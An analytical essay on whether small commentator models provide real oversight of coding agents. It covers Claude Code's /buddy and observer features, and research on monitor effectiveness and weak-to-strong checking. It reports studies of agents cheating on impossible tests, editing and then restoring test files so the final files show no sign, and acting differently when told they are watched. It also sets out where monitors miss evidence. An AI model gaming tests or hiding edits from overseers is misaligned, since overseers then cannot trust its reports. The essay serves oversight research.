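# Small models that comment on a larger coding agent's turns: useful oversight or only its appearance

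## What a turn-by-turn commentator is, and what it can see and do

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. Given a request in ordinary language, it reads and edits files, runs commands, and uses the results to choose its next step, until it hands the work back to the user. One example is Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, which runs in the terminal, code editors, a desktop app and the browser, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs*.

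Some tools pair the coding agent with a second model, usually smaller and cheaper, that reads each stretch of work and may write a short message about it. The second model is called a commentator, and its message a remark. The commentator might point out that the agent weakened a test to make it pass, or joke about the length of a function, but it does none of the task. The question is whether its remarks stop mistakes that would otherwise reach the user or only make the work look supervised. Much of the answer depends on what text the commentator gets to read and who receives the remark while there is still time to use it.

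A language model only produces text, so an agent acts through tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of text in a fixed format, such as a request to open a file or run the tests. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. A turn is everything the agent does from when it receives a message until it hands back or pauses. For example, an agent asked to fix a failing login test might search the code, open two files, edit one, run the tests, see a failure, edit again and rerun the tests. That turn contains seven tool calls, and the user may read only the summary at the end.

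At any one time, a model can only take into account what fits in its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Large models now have long context windows. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to Claude Code in November, has a window of a million tokens (Anthropic, 2026). But the commentator has its own context window, which starts empty. It doesn't contain the files the agent opened or the agent's reasons for its choices unless the program copies them in. The program normally copies a digest, a shortened record of the turn, and the commentator has to judge the turn from that.

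The main reason to use a small model for this is money. *Claude Code Buddy/Companion* (2026), an outside analysis of one such feature, assumes that each remark takes 500 to 1,000 tokens of input and at most 50 of output. It prices Haiku, Anthropic's line of small models, at $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens, against $15 and $75 for the much larger Opus. At those prices, a remark from Haiku costs $0.0002 to $0.0003 (the analysis gives about $0.0001, which is a bit low for its own numbers), so a user who gets through a hundred turns a day costs the company two or three cents. The same hundred remarks from Opus would cost $1.10 to $1.90. Keeping the input short matters as much as using a small model, because a commentator that read 100,000 tokens of files and test output after every turn would cost about $2.50 a day even at the Haiku price.

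The other reason to use a small model is speed. Small models generally answer sooner, and a remark about a finished turn is worth little once the user has moved on. The commentator doesn't slow the agent down, whatever its size, because the program starts it and carries on without waiting. A large model's remarks would just come later and cost more.

### The /buddy creature of April 2026

On 1 April 2026 Anthropic announced a command called `/buddy` in the Claude Code changelog, inviting users to "hatch a small creature that watches you code". The creature was one of eighteen species, including a cat, a duck and a dragon, and was drawn in text characters beside the input box. A model wrote its name and personality. In practice the creature commented on the agent's turns, although the changelog described it as watching the user.

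*Claude Code Buddy/Companion* is based on six `/buddy` files in the leaked source map for version 2.1.88. A source map links a compiled program back to the code its programmers wrote. The build process had removed the feature from the public program in that version, so the files show how the feature was designed, but not how it behaved in use.

The user sends a message and the agent works through its turn. The program calls a function named `fireCompanionObserver` only when the whole loop has ended, and gives it the conversation's messages without waiting for an answer. If a short piece of text comes back, the program stores it as the creature's current reaction and draws it in a speech bubble 34 characters wide. The bubble stays up for about ten seconds, dimming over the last three, and scrolling dismisses it. *Claude Code Buddy* (2026), a second analysis from the same site, adds that a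 terminal narrower than 100 columns has no room for the bubble and shows at most 24 characters of the remark. On its reading of the code, the program also hides the creature whenever a dialog is open, presumably to keep it out of the way. This includes the dialog that asks permission for a shell command, so no remark is on the screen while the user decides whether the command may run.

Anthropic told the main model about the creature in a note that the program added to the conversation once per session. The note described the creature as "a separate watcher" and instructed the model to stay out of its way by replying in one line or less if the user addressed the creature by name. The creature's remarks went to the interface and not into the conversation, so the agent could not act on them. For a remark to change any code, the user had to notice it within ten seconds, believe it and type something.

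It is less certain what wrote the remarks, because the file that generated them, `observer.ts`, was missing from the leaked source. *Claude Code Buddy/Companion* infers a single call to Haiku or a similar small model, since the output was short, the call came once per turn, and another part of the program makes small side requests in the same way. It also supplies a guessed prompt, which asks for a reaction in thirty words or fewer. That is a sensible guess, but *save buddy*, a third-party rebuild of the feature, gets its remarks from `buddy_react`, an address on Anthropic's servers that Anthropic never publicly documented. *save buddy* says the original used this address too. If so, the prompt and the choice of model may have been stored on the server, in which case the missing file would not have revealed them.

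After each response, the rebuild reads the last twelve lines of the transcript and classifies the turn as a test failure, an error, a large change or an ordinary turn. It falls back on ready-made lines when the server does not answer. In a speech bubble, these look much like comments from a model that has read the code.

It is also unclear how often the original commented. *Claude Code Buddy* describes a first-day session in which the creature made no automatic remarks and produced a line only when the user typed the command to pet it. Users who wrote about the feature afterwards remembered in-character feedback on their code, so the automatic remarks probably began later. The program computed each creature's scores for debugging, patience, chaos, wisdom and snark from the user's account ID. Nobody outside Anthropic seems to know whether those scores shaped the remarks. If they did, the account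 ID made some users' commentators more likely than others to mention bugs.

Anthropic removed `/buddy` within days. The additions and changes in the changelog for 8 and 9 April do not mention it, and users guessed that it had cost too much. That would be a little surprising at an estimated two or three cents a day for a busy user, unless the real inputs were much longer than estimated or very many people had hatched a creature. One user asked for the remarks to go into the agent's context so that the agent could respond to them.

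### The observer agent of July 2026

Something close to that appeared in Claude Code in July. The only public account of it appears to be Claude Fast's *Claude Code Observer Agents*. Claude Fast sells a kit of agents for Claude Code, one of which checks the work of another, so it has some interest in the idea catching on. But the company inspected versions 2.1.207 to 2.1.209 of the program itself, quotes the text it found there at length, and separates its guesses about Anthropic's motives from its findings.

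A user turns the feature on with an environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts), but a second switch on Anthropic's servers must also be on. The user then adds an `observer` line to the file that defines the working agent, naming another agent to watch it. The program then starts the observer whenever the working agent runs.

After each of the worker's turns, the program assembles a digest of tool calls, tool results, user messages, and a marker giving the reason the turn ended. The program cuts off each entry at 2,000 characters, about forty or fifty lines of ordinary code, and notes how many characters are missing. It seems to keep the beginning of an entry, so the digest may lose the outcome of a long test run, which is usually printed at the end. If these four kinds of entry are the complete list, the digest also leaves out the worker's own explanations to the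 user. An observer could then find that the worker never ran the tests, but not that it claimed they had passed.

The observer can respond only through a tool that sends a report of at most 1,000 characters to the worker and nobody else. Anthropic tells the observer that "the expected steady state is silence" and that it should write only when it has something useful to report, such as a mistake that is about to grow or a constraint the worker has overlooked.

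A report reaches the worker between turns, with a label that marks it as advice and includes instructions not to reply, not to treat the report as the user's approval for anything, and never to change permission settings at an observer's request. Anthropic introduced a similar rule in June for messages between separate Claude Code sessions, which gives the account some outside support. The observer cannot block, pause or veto anything. If the worker finishes before the report is ready, the program drops the report. This could happen often on short tasks, because a worker that needs only one turn may finish before the observer has a digest to read. Claude Fast recommends observers for long jobs because of their cost, and the risk of dropped reports on short tasks is another reason to do so.

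When an observer stays silent, the user can't tell whether it found nothing wrong or never started. Anthropic's documentation suggests the second is a real possibility. *Create custom subagents*, the official guide to the files that define such agents, had no `observer` field in its table on 16 July 2026. By 23 November the table had three more rows, but still no `observer`. According to the November version, Claude Code ignores any field it does not recognise, reports no error, and records the field's name only in a debug log. So if Anthropic has withdrawn the feature, a file that names an observer will still load and the worker will run as usual, but nothing will be watching it. It is unclear whether Anthropic has withdrawn the feature, though the switch on its servers would let it do so without releasing a new version.

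The observer in this design does not have to be small. According to Anthropic, an agent's definition can name a model, including Haiku, and an agent whose definition names none runs on the same model as the conversation that started it. Claude Fast describes the observer's file as an ordinary agent definition, so a user could presumably write `model: haiku` to get a small commentator, though Claude Fast does not report trying it. Its published example names no model for the worker or the observer, so anyone who copies it gets, by default, an observer as large as the agent it watches. Anthropic has also stopped using a small model by default for its built-in code-search agent, which ran on Haiku until version 2.1.198 and has since taken its model from the main conversation.

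Users can also build something similar with hooks, a documented feature that lets them have Claude Code run scripts at fixed points in its work. Since early June, according to the changelog, a hook at the end of a turn can return feedback to the agent and keep the turn going. Such a script could send the last part of the transcript to a small model and return its remark to the agent, which is roughly what that user requested. Claude Code would presumably have to wait for the script before handing control back to the user, so this version could no longer be said to cause no delay.

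### Gates, advisors and reviewers

Three other arrangements also check a coding agent's work or offer a second opinion on it, but evidence about them does not automatically apply to a commentator.

A gate is a check that can stop an action before it runs. It doesn't have to involve a model. Anthropic gives the example of a hook that searches each shell command for database words such as INSERT or DELETE and blocks the command if it finds one. Claude Code's auto mode puts a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, in a similar position. The agent has to wait for a gate, and in June Anthropic cut the classifier's reasoning on routine actions to make it faster. The change also reduced how often Claude Code blocked an action because the classifier had failed to evaluate it. A broken gate is hard to miss because it stops the agent's work, which a broken commentator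 does not.

An on-call advisor is a model, often larger than the agent, that answers when the agent asks. The changelog has mentioned an experimental Advisor Tool since April. An advisor is little help with a mistake the agent doesn't suspect, because the agent has to ask first. But the agent has already stopped to use the advisor's answer when it arrives, which isn't the case with a commentator's remark.

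A pull request is a finished set of changes that a developer proposes to merge into the shared code, and a reviewer reads it before the merge. Claude Code's `/code-review` command looks for correctness bugs at an effort level the user picks, and can post its findings as comments on the pull request. The heavier `/ultrareview` runs several agents in parallel in the cloud. Both commands examine the change itself, whereas a commentator gets a shortened account of how the agent made it.

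| Role | What it sees | When it acts | Whom it can stop |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Commentator | Recent messages or a digest of the turn | After the turn, while nothing waits for it | Nobody. A `/buddy` remark reached only the user; an observer's report reaches only the agent |
| Gate | The action about to run, plus whatever context its designers supply | Before the action, while the agent waits | The agent, for that action |
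| On-call advisor | What the agent or the program passes along, up to the whole conversation | When the agent asks | Nobody, though the agent has paused for the answer |
| Pull-request reviewer | The finished change, often with the surrounding code | After the work and before the merge | Whoever wants to merge, if the team requires the reviewer's approval |

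## What makes a comment oversight rather than its appearance

A commenting model cannot stop anything, so its comments can improve the work only by changing what the agent or the user does. The comments' outcome effect is the difference in final results between work done with them and the same kind of work done without them. Comments are useful oversight if they reduce the number of consequential errors in the result, meaning mistakes or oversteps by the agent that would matter to the user. They are apparent oversight if they raise confidence in the work without improving its results.

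Researchers who study human oversight of AI use much the same standard. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and works out what a person needs to achieve it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. Both papers are about people who supervise AI systems in high-risk work, such as radiology. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as something people do, so by their definition a commentator could at most be a warning tool for a human overseer, and one that reports only to the agent would have no overseer to warn. But the standard concerns results, and it makes as much sense for a model's remarks as for a person's.

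Other writers define the appearance of oversight by how the reviewer behaves. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, contrasts ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, with substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but weaken it. A standard based on outcomes is harder to meet, because a commentator could diligently question the evidence on every turn and still change nothing.

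Asking users whether the remarks help isn't enough to establish that they provide oversight, because people can be confident in work that is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the supplied checks did not reveal. The defect remained in 43 of the 71 attempts where this happened, and in 34 of those 43 the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study had no commentator, so it can't show whether remarks would have improved or worsened these results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring what overseers detect, how well they intervene, how much time and effort they spend, and whether the work recovers.

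Comments can also improve results while making the user overconfident. Suppose they help a user catch 50% of the agent's errors instead of 40%, and the user comes to believe that hardly any get through. The comments are useful on that task, but the user may then trust the agent with another task where catching half the errors isn't nearly enough.

### Five things that have to go right

A comment can avert an error only if the digest contains the evidence, and sometimes it can't. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) recorded coding agents' sessions from outside their sandbox. In one session, a command tried to send two packets to the network, probably while checking for updates. The operating system's network counter registered the packets, but the transcript didn't, and a language model that reviewed the session missed the attempt. The packets were probably harmless, but a more capable reviewer with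 the same transcript would have missed them too.

The commentator then has to recognise the problem and mention it. It may recognise a problem and still not mention it, because its instructions may be to stay silent unless it is sure, or to be funny. The remark has to reach a person or agent who can act, in time, and they have to act correctly, not just react. Gaube and colleagues list similar conditions for human overseers: the information must be available, the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly and be able to act, and an intervention must be feasible. Their list has no separate step for speaking up, which a commentator needs because it relies on someone else to intervene.

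The rates in the following example are invented. Each rate applies only to the errors that got through the previous step, so the rates can be multiplied even if the steps depend on one another.

| Step | Invented rate | Errors left, of 100 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The digest contains the evidence | 0.7 | 70 |
| The commentator recognises the problem | 0.6 | 42 |
| It writes a remark about the problem | 0.8 | 34 |
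| The remark arrives in time at someone able to act | 0.9 | 30 |
| That person or agent corrects the error | 0.5 | 15 |

None of these rates is terrible, but the remarks avert only about 15 errors in 100. The commentator flags 34% of consequential errors (the catch rate), more than twice the share averted. A commentator that recognised every problem in the digest would avert 25 errors in 100. Keeping the same small model but getting the recipient to act correctly every time would avert 30.

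Some evidence from other kinds of work suggests that the response to a problem can matter more than recognizing it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict when an agent was going to fail, and had it either undo the agent's last action or add a warning. Without the critic, the agents failed 30 to 43% of the time on a question-answering benchmark. The paper estimates that even if the critic had predicted perfectly and undone actions only in runs that would otherwise have failed, the success rate would have risen by just 4 to 8 percentage points. These agents were answering questions rather than writing code, and a commentator can't undo actions, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

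People who check an agent's work themselves miss errors at similar stages. Dissanayake and colleagues found that, in the 71 attempts with a hidden defect, participants went beyond the required check in 65, tested something relevant to the task in 40, produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35, understood that evidence in 30 and fixed the defect in 26. Participants fixed the defect in other ways in two more attempts.

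### The checking that was there before

Suppose the user in the invented example used to catch 40 of every 100 errors by reading the agent's changes, about the same rate as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, who fixed 28 of 71. The remarks now avert 15 of every 100 errors before the user starts reading. If the user still catches 40% of the remaining 85, that is another 34, for a total of 49 errors averted or caught. The remarks raise the total by only nine because the user would have caught six of the 15 anyway.

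The gain shrinks if the remarks make the user less careful. If the user catches a share *c* of the remaining errors, the total is 15.12 + 84.88 × *c*, which equals 40 when *c* is 24.88 / 84.88, or about 29%. If *c* is lower than that, the user would catch more errors without the commentator.

A user could plausibly relax enough to fall from 40% to 29%. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people who checked circuit boards after a robot inspector found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.2 of those five. The same proportional drop would take the user in the example from 40% to about 31% and leave a gain of roughly two errors in 100. However, the robot marked about 95% of defects correctly, so people had more reason to rely on it than anyone would have to rely on this commentator.

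The calculation assumes that all errors matter equally, that the agent makes as many errors with the remarks as without them, and that the remarks never make correct work worse. It also assumes that the remaining errors are no harder for the user to find than the ones the remarks averted. I expect this last assumption to fail fairly often, because a small model is likely to notice the same obvious problems as a person.

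If the user would have caught all 15 errors without the remarks and stays as careful as before, they will find 25 of the remaining 85. That is also 29%, and the remarks have not increased the total number of errors caught.

Remarks can also do damage on turns where nothing was wrong. Vasudev and colleagues calculate the change in success rate as *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*, where *p* is the share of runs that fail without the critic, *r* is the share of those failures that it rescues, and *d* is the share of successful runs that it spoils. The critic helps only if *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*). In a simulation of household tasks, the critic rescued about 12% of one agent's failures and spoiled about 56% of its successes, so it could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed about 89% of the time, and the critic helped a little. On the question-answering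 benchmark, where failures were less common, it lowered another agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points. Yet the critic was good by the usual measure, since it rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time.

Comments are less likely to do more good than harm when the coding agent usually succeeds. If one turn in ten contains a consequential error, the comments in the invented example prevent about 1.5 errors in every 100 turns. They do more good than harm only if they spoil fewer than 1.7% of the 90 sound turns.

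### Hard cases

Suppose the commentator correctly points out that the agent deleted a failing test, but the speech bubble fades before the user sees it. The comment has no effect on the outcome. If the user had forgotten that the commentator existed, the comment doesn't raise their confidence either and is merely wasted. But if the user accepts the work more readily because something was watching, the commentator provides only the appearance of oversight, even though its comment was correct. Sterz and colleagues conclude something similar about human supervisors who can only watch, or whose interventions make no real difference.

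A wrong remark can still help. If the commentator wrongly claims that a function never closes a file, the user may open the function to check and notice that it writes to the wrong folder. This improvement counts towards the outcome effect, but the five-step calculation leaves it out because the commentator never recognised the folder error. A reminder on a timer might have helped just as much. Testing whether the commentator's judgement added anything would require comparing its remarks with placebo remarks of the same length and tone that have nothing to do with the turn. Any such benefit may also be brief. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects on the task straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though the second figure comes from only six people.

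Silence is harder to judge, because a commentator that found nothing to report looks the same as one that never processed the turn. Suppose again that one turn in ten contains a consequential error, and that the commentator flags 34% of those turns and 5% of the sound ones. After a silent turn, the chance of an error is about 7%, down from 10%. If the commentator never started, the chance is still 10%. A user who reads silence as approval is mistaken in both cases, but more so in the second. Silence doesn't change the turn, so a commentator that rarely comments has to prove useful over many turns, and testing it requires some turns that are known to contain errors.

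An agent may also behave better merely because it is watched. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) names this the "Synthetic Hawthorne Effect", after people's tendency to change their behaviour when observed. Ghosh tested it on a coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, using 60 programming tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so any pass meant the agent had cheated. The agent cheated on 22 tasks when its instructions did not mention cheating or observation. Telling it that an AI reviewer would read the transcript afterwards cut this to 8, and telling it "This session is recorded" cut it to 6. A plain rule against special-casing the tests cut it to 1.

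No reviewer made any remarks during those tasks, so the announcement alone reduced the cheating. A team that installed a commentator, told the agent about it and saw cheating fall by that much could easily credit the remarks by mistake. The improvement would be real, but one sentence in the instructions could have produced it. The July observer probably gets no such benefit before its first report, because according to Claude Fast the worker has no sign until then that anything is watching it.

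Monitoring can also change what agents write more than what they do. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents posted about their own tasks twice as often when told that a human auditor reviewed their shared chat, and most of these posts flagged a contradictory test. Cheating fell only slightly, and the paper treats that comparison as exploratory. Judging those agents by their messages would have overstated the improvement.

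Finally, a remark that had no effect at the time may help weeks later, when someone investigates an incident. Gaube and colleagues include oversight that works over days or weeks to prevent future harm, and it seems right to count such delayed effects here too. If a saved remark helps a team find a cause and prevent a repeat, it has improved later work. But a full log already provides most of this help. In three of the sessions that Ghosh recorded, the agent edited the test file so that an impossible check would pass, ran the tests, and restored the file in its next call. The log recorded the edit, though the final files showed no sign of it. A remark might still help an investigator find the right place in a long log, if the program saves the remark.

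### Is a cheap look better than none?

The best argument for keeping a cheap, imperfect commentator goes roughly like this:

1. Without remarks, a fair number of consequential errors get past both the agent and the user.
2. The commentator flags some errors that they would have missed.
3. Often enough, someone corrects the error because of the remark.
4. The remarks do little damage to sound work or to the checks that people already make.
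5. The errors averted are worth more than the money and attention that the remarks cost.

So the remarks are worth having, even though most errors still get through.

The first four premises are empirical. The fifth is partly a value judgement, because it depends on how bad a leaked password is compared with many small interruptions. With a small model, the demand on the reader's attention is likely to be the larger burden, because reading a hundred remarks a day at five seconds each takes more than eight minutes.

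Experiments with human inspectors give the argument some support. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for rare targets, alone or in pairs working one after the other. Second inspectors who could see the first one's marks searched for less time, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. In theory, two independent inspectors who each find 70% of the targets would find 91% between them, although Cymek notes that people who share a task are rarely independent. A second person looking at the whole image is also a much better check than a small model reading a digest, so the gain from a commentator could be much smaller.

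Someone who thinks that the commentator is worse than nothing would argue instead:

1. Users take a steady stream of remarks as a sign that something is checking the work.
2. They therefore check less themselves, or give the agent riskier work.
3. The extra harm from this is greater than the harm that the remarks avert.
4. Without the remarks, users would have kept checking, or would have put in a stronger check such as a gate.

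So removing the commentator would improve the results.

These premises are also empirical, except that comparing the harms again requires judging how much each one matters. Sterz and colleagues report a related criticism of human oversight, that it can legitimise flawed AI systems. Some people would add that it is wrong to let users believe in supervision that isn't there, whatever the results. No experiment could settle that moral claim, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

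If users check an agent's work less because a small model comments on it, that leaves them worse off only if they miss more errors than the comments prevent. Critics often skip this comparison and show only that users check less. Some users check very little to begin with. If an agent works overnight and nobody reads its changes in the morning, any error the comments prevent is a gain, as long as they don't throw the agent off course. It is harder to know whether the user would have left the agent running overnight without a commentator.

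## Whether a weaker model can recognise a stronger model's mistakes

In the invented example, the commentator recognised 60% of the problems for which the digest contained the evidence. The usual argument for why a small model might manage this, even if it couldn't have done the task itself, is that checking work is easier than producing it. A reviewer also needs to find only one fault, while the agent has to get everything right, and a second model doesn't have to finish the task.

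How well a weaker model can recognise a stronger model's coding mistakes depends on the mistake. Suppose the agent can't make a test for double refunds pass, so it deletes the test. The digest then contains an edit that removes the test and a test run with no failures. The commentator can recognise this mistake without knowing how refunds work, as long as it knows that deleting a failing test is rarely the right fix. A script that counts the tests before and after each turn could catch many of these deletions without a model.

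Suppose the agent writes a function for withdrawals that reads the balance, checks that there is enough money, and saves the new balance. If two withdrawals of $80 reach an account holding $100 at the same moment, both can read $100, pass the check and save a balance of $20, even though the bank has paid out $160. Each line looks right, and any test that makes one withdrawal at a time will pass. A small model may have learned that this pattern is risky, but it still has to work out whether two withdrawals can run at once, whether the calling code already prevents that, and whether the database would reject the second save. That is most of the reasoning the agent should have done, and the digest may not include the files needed to do it.

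A reviewer that accepts or rejects the whole work has the advantage that it can stop at the first fault it finds. This helps a commentator less, because if a turn contains five faults and the remark mentions one, the other four are still there. Even a reviewer has to check everything to know that a turn is sound, and most turns presumably are.

A coding agent's pressure to finish comes from its training and instructions, which push it towards a completed task. Its conversation is also full of its own reasons for what it did. A model that only reviews doesn't have these problems. *Broken by Default* (2026) gives this idea some support. It took 89 pieces of code that a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable and asked the models that wrote them to look for security problems. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. However, they knew what kind of fault to look for, and a model that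 called all code vulnerable would have scored 89. Each model was also reviewing its own code, so the improvement came from asking for a review, not from adding a second model.

Reviewing work in a new session may not help much by itself. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on thirty pieces of its own work, ten of them code, with five errors planted in each. Claude found 27% of the errors in a new session and 28% in the session that had produced the work. It raised somewhat fewer false alarms in the new session, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

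### When checking means solving the problem again

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. Anyone can check a finished Sudoku by looking along the rows, columns and boxes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems, none of them about code. They measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If 60% of a solver's answers are correct, and 75% of those the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for questions about science or general knowledge, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver.

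Code contains both kinds of problem. The deleted test is like Sudoku, because the evidence is on the page and the rule is simple. Whether a library function still accepts a certain argument is more like a knowledge question. A small model that has never seen the current version of the library can't find the answer by reading the agent's edit more carefully.

A model may solve a problem itself to check an answer, even when there is an easier way to check. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked to check an answer often work out their own first and compare the two. This goes wrong when the checker can't solve the problem. In 39% of the cases where a checker rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers, although extra ability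 helped little on the hardest problems. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each had one right answer. A coding task often has many acceptable solutions, so a commentator that compares the agent's work with its own solution could object to acceptable code because it is different.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) deals with cases where checking answers is harder than producing them. If a model produces many answers to the same question, one of them is often correct, but the system can't tell which. The paper tries to identify the correct answer more reliably by combining several weak checkers. Simply averaging their scores can make the results worse, because it gives poor checkers as much weight as good ones.

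The claim that checking is easier holds for only some of the mistakes that coding agents make, so examples like the deleted test are a poor guide to a small model's overall catch rate.

### Critics trained to review code

Training a weak model to review can improve its reviews. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) was an early paper on this. *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used human feedback to train critics of code. Both papers aimed to help people judge a model's work. Later researchers began to train critics by whether their advice led another model to a better answer, which a computer can measure without human feedback.

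Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for programming problems. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion parameters, both to write the code and as the starting point for the critic. They first trained the critic to imitate critiques that a model had written after seeing the results of running the code. Then they used reinforcement learning:

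1. The code-writing model attempts a problem.
2. The critic writes several different critiques of the attempt, without seeing any test results.
3. The code-writing model revises its attempt once for each critique, and a program runs the tests on each revision.
4. Training makes the critic more likely to write critiques like those that led to passing code, and less likely to write critiques like the others.

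Xie and colleagues then tested the critic on code written by GPT-4o, a model it had not trained with. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT-4o solved after one round of criticism.

| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 20.6 | 32.3 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder without critic training | 20.2 | 35.4 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o itself | 21.0 | 34.8 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder after critic training | 23.0 | 33.4 | 77.8 |

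CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, is the best test of a weak critic because Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.9% of the problems on its own, whereas it did nearly as well as GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench and MBPP+. Without training, its critiques on CodeContests turned 3.5% of GPT-4o's solutions from wrong to right and 3.9% from right to wrong. After training, the figures were 5.0% and 2.6%. Five rounds of critiques from the trained critic raised GPT-4o's success rate to 25.5%, while five rounds from the untrained one lowered it to 19.5%.

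This is evidence that a weaker model can learn to help a stronger one with code. But the trained critic did worse than the untrained one on LiveCodeBench. Averaged over the three benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 44.8% after one round of criticism from the trained critic, compared with 44.4% when it criticised itself.

These success rates also depend on how good the critic's advice was and what GPT-4o did with it, so they don't measure recognition alone. In a more direct test, the trained critic had to pick the better of two GPT-4o answers. It was right 64.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A separate score for telling passing code from failing code rose from 61 to 69 out of 100 during the imitation stage and barely changed during reinforcement learning. Yet almost all of the improvement in Qwen2.5-Coder's own success rate came from reinforcement learning, which seems to have improved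 the critic's advice more than its ability to notice faults. *Critique-RL* (2025) addresses this kind of problem by training separately for judging correctly and for giving helpful feedback.

Xie and colleagues also tried untrained critics of different sizes, all of which saw the results of running the code. They conclude that a critic less capable than the code-writing model usually makes things worse, but their results don't show this very clearly. A 7-billion-parameter critic lowered a 14-billion model's success rate by 9% and made no difference to a 32-billion model's, while a 14-billion critic improved the 32-billion model's by 30%. The percentages suggest that each model solved only about ten problems on its own, so the 9% fall may mean one fewer problem solved. The largest critic did help the 32-billion model most, improving its success rate by 50%.

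A commentator has a harder job than these critics, which read the whole problem and a complete, fairly short program, and could write a long analysis. A commentator might get a digest of forty tool calls and have room for thirty words. It is also usually a general-purpose model with a prompt, like the untrained critic in the table, since neither of the Claude Code features described earlier is known to use a model trained for commenting.

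### What happens as the agent gets better

A commentator that works well with today's agent may do worse with a stronger one, because stronger agents make fewer mistakes but those that remain can be harder to see. Zhou and colleagues had fifteen models check one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap wasn't simply due to the stronger model failing on harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made visible slips, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason correctly from it.

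Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so shared habits could explain some of that drop. But nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern, including in general knowledge and reasoning, and it probably applies to code as well. A missing import produces an error that anyone can see, but an agent that misunderstands the requirement can still write clean code, matching tests and a convincing summary.

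In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues also found that a small checker can sometimes replace a large one. They compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as filters that discard wrong answers. With strong solvers, the two were about equally useful because neither helped much. Even GPT-4o improved the results by at most about ten percentage points. If a team finds that its small commentator performs as well as a large one, it should check that both give better results than having no commentator.

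A strong checker with a weak solver worked much better. On one group of mathematics problems, the small model Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 percentage points lower than the larger Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points. This suggests some teams might do better with a cheap agent and an expensive reviewer than the other way round. But filtering requires many answers to choose from, and a coding agent normally produces one.

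Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Under this system the chance that an overseer with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

so a player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one game in eleven. But a model that is 400 points weaker in general may be more or less than 400 points weaker at a particular kind of oversight. Engels and colleagues therefore had models play four oversight games and fitted lines relating skill in each game to general ability.

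At a gap of 400 points in general capability, the estimated success rate of oversight is 51.7% in a debate, where the overseer judges between two opposing arguments. It is 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% when the overseer inspects code for a planted fault, and 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. These figures are for the best arrangement the calculation allowed, including chains of models in which each oversees a slightly stronger one. On the same assumptions, a single weak model overseeing the strong one directly could do no better.

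In all four games the stronger model plays against the overseer, so the estimates apply more to deliberate concealment than to honest mistakes. The differences between the games are probably more informative than the exact percentages. They show that the same gap in ability does not reduce the overseer's success equally in every game, and that an overseer does better when the task presents the relevant arguments. The code game is also a small exception to the pattern Zhou and colleagues found. Stronger models won more often because more of their altered programs met the rules of the game, but the faults in those programs were no harder to find.

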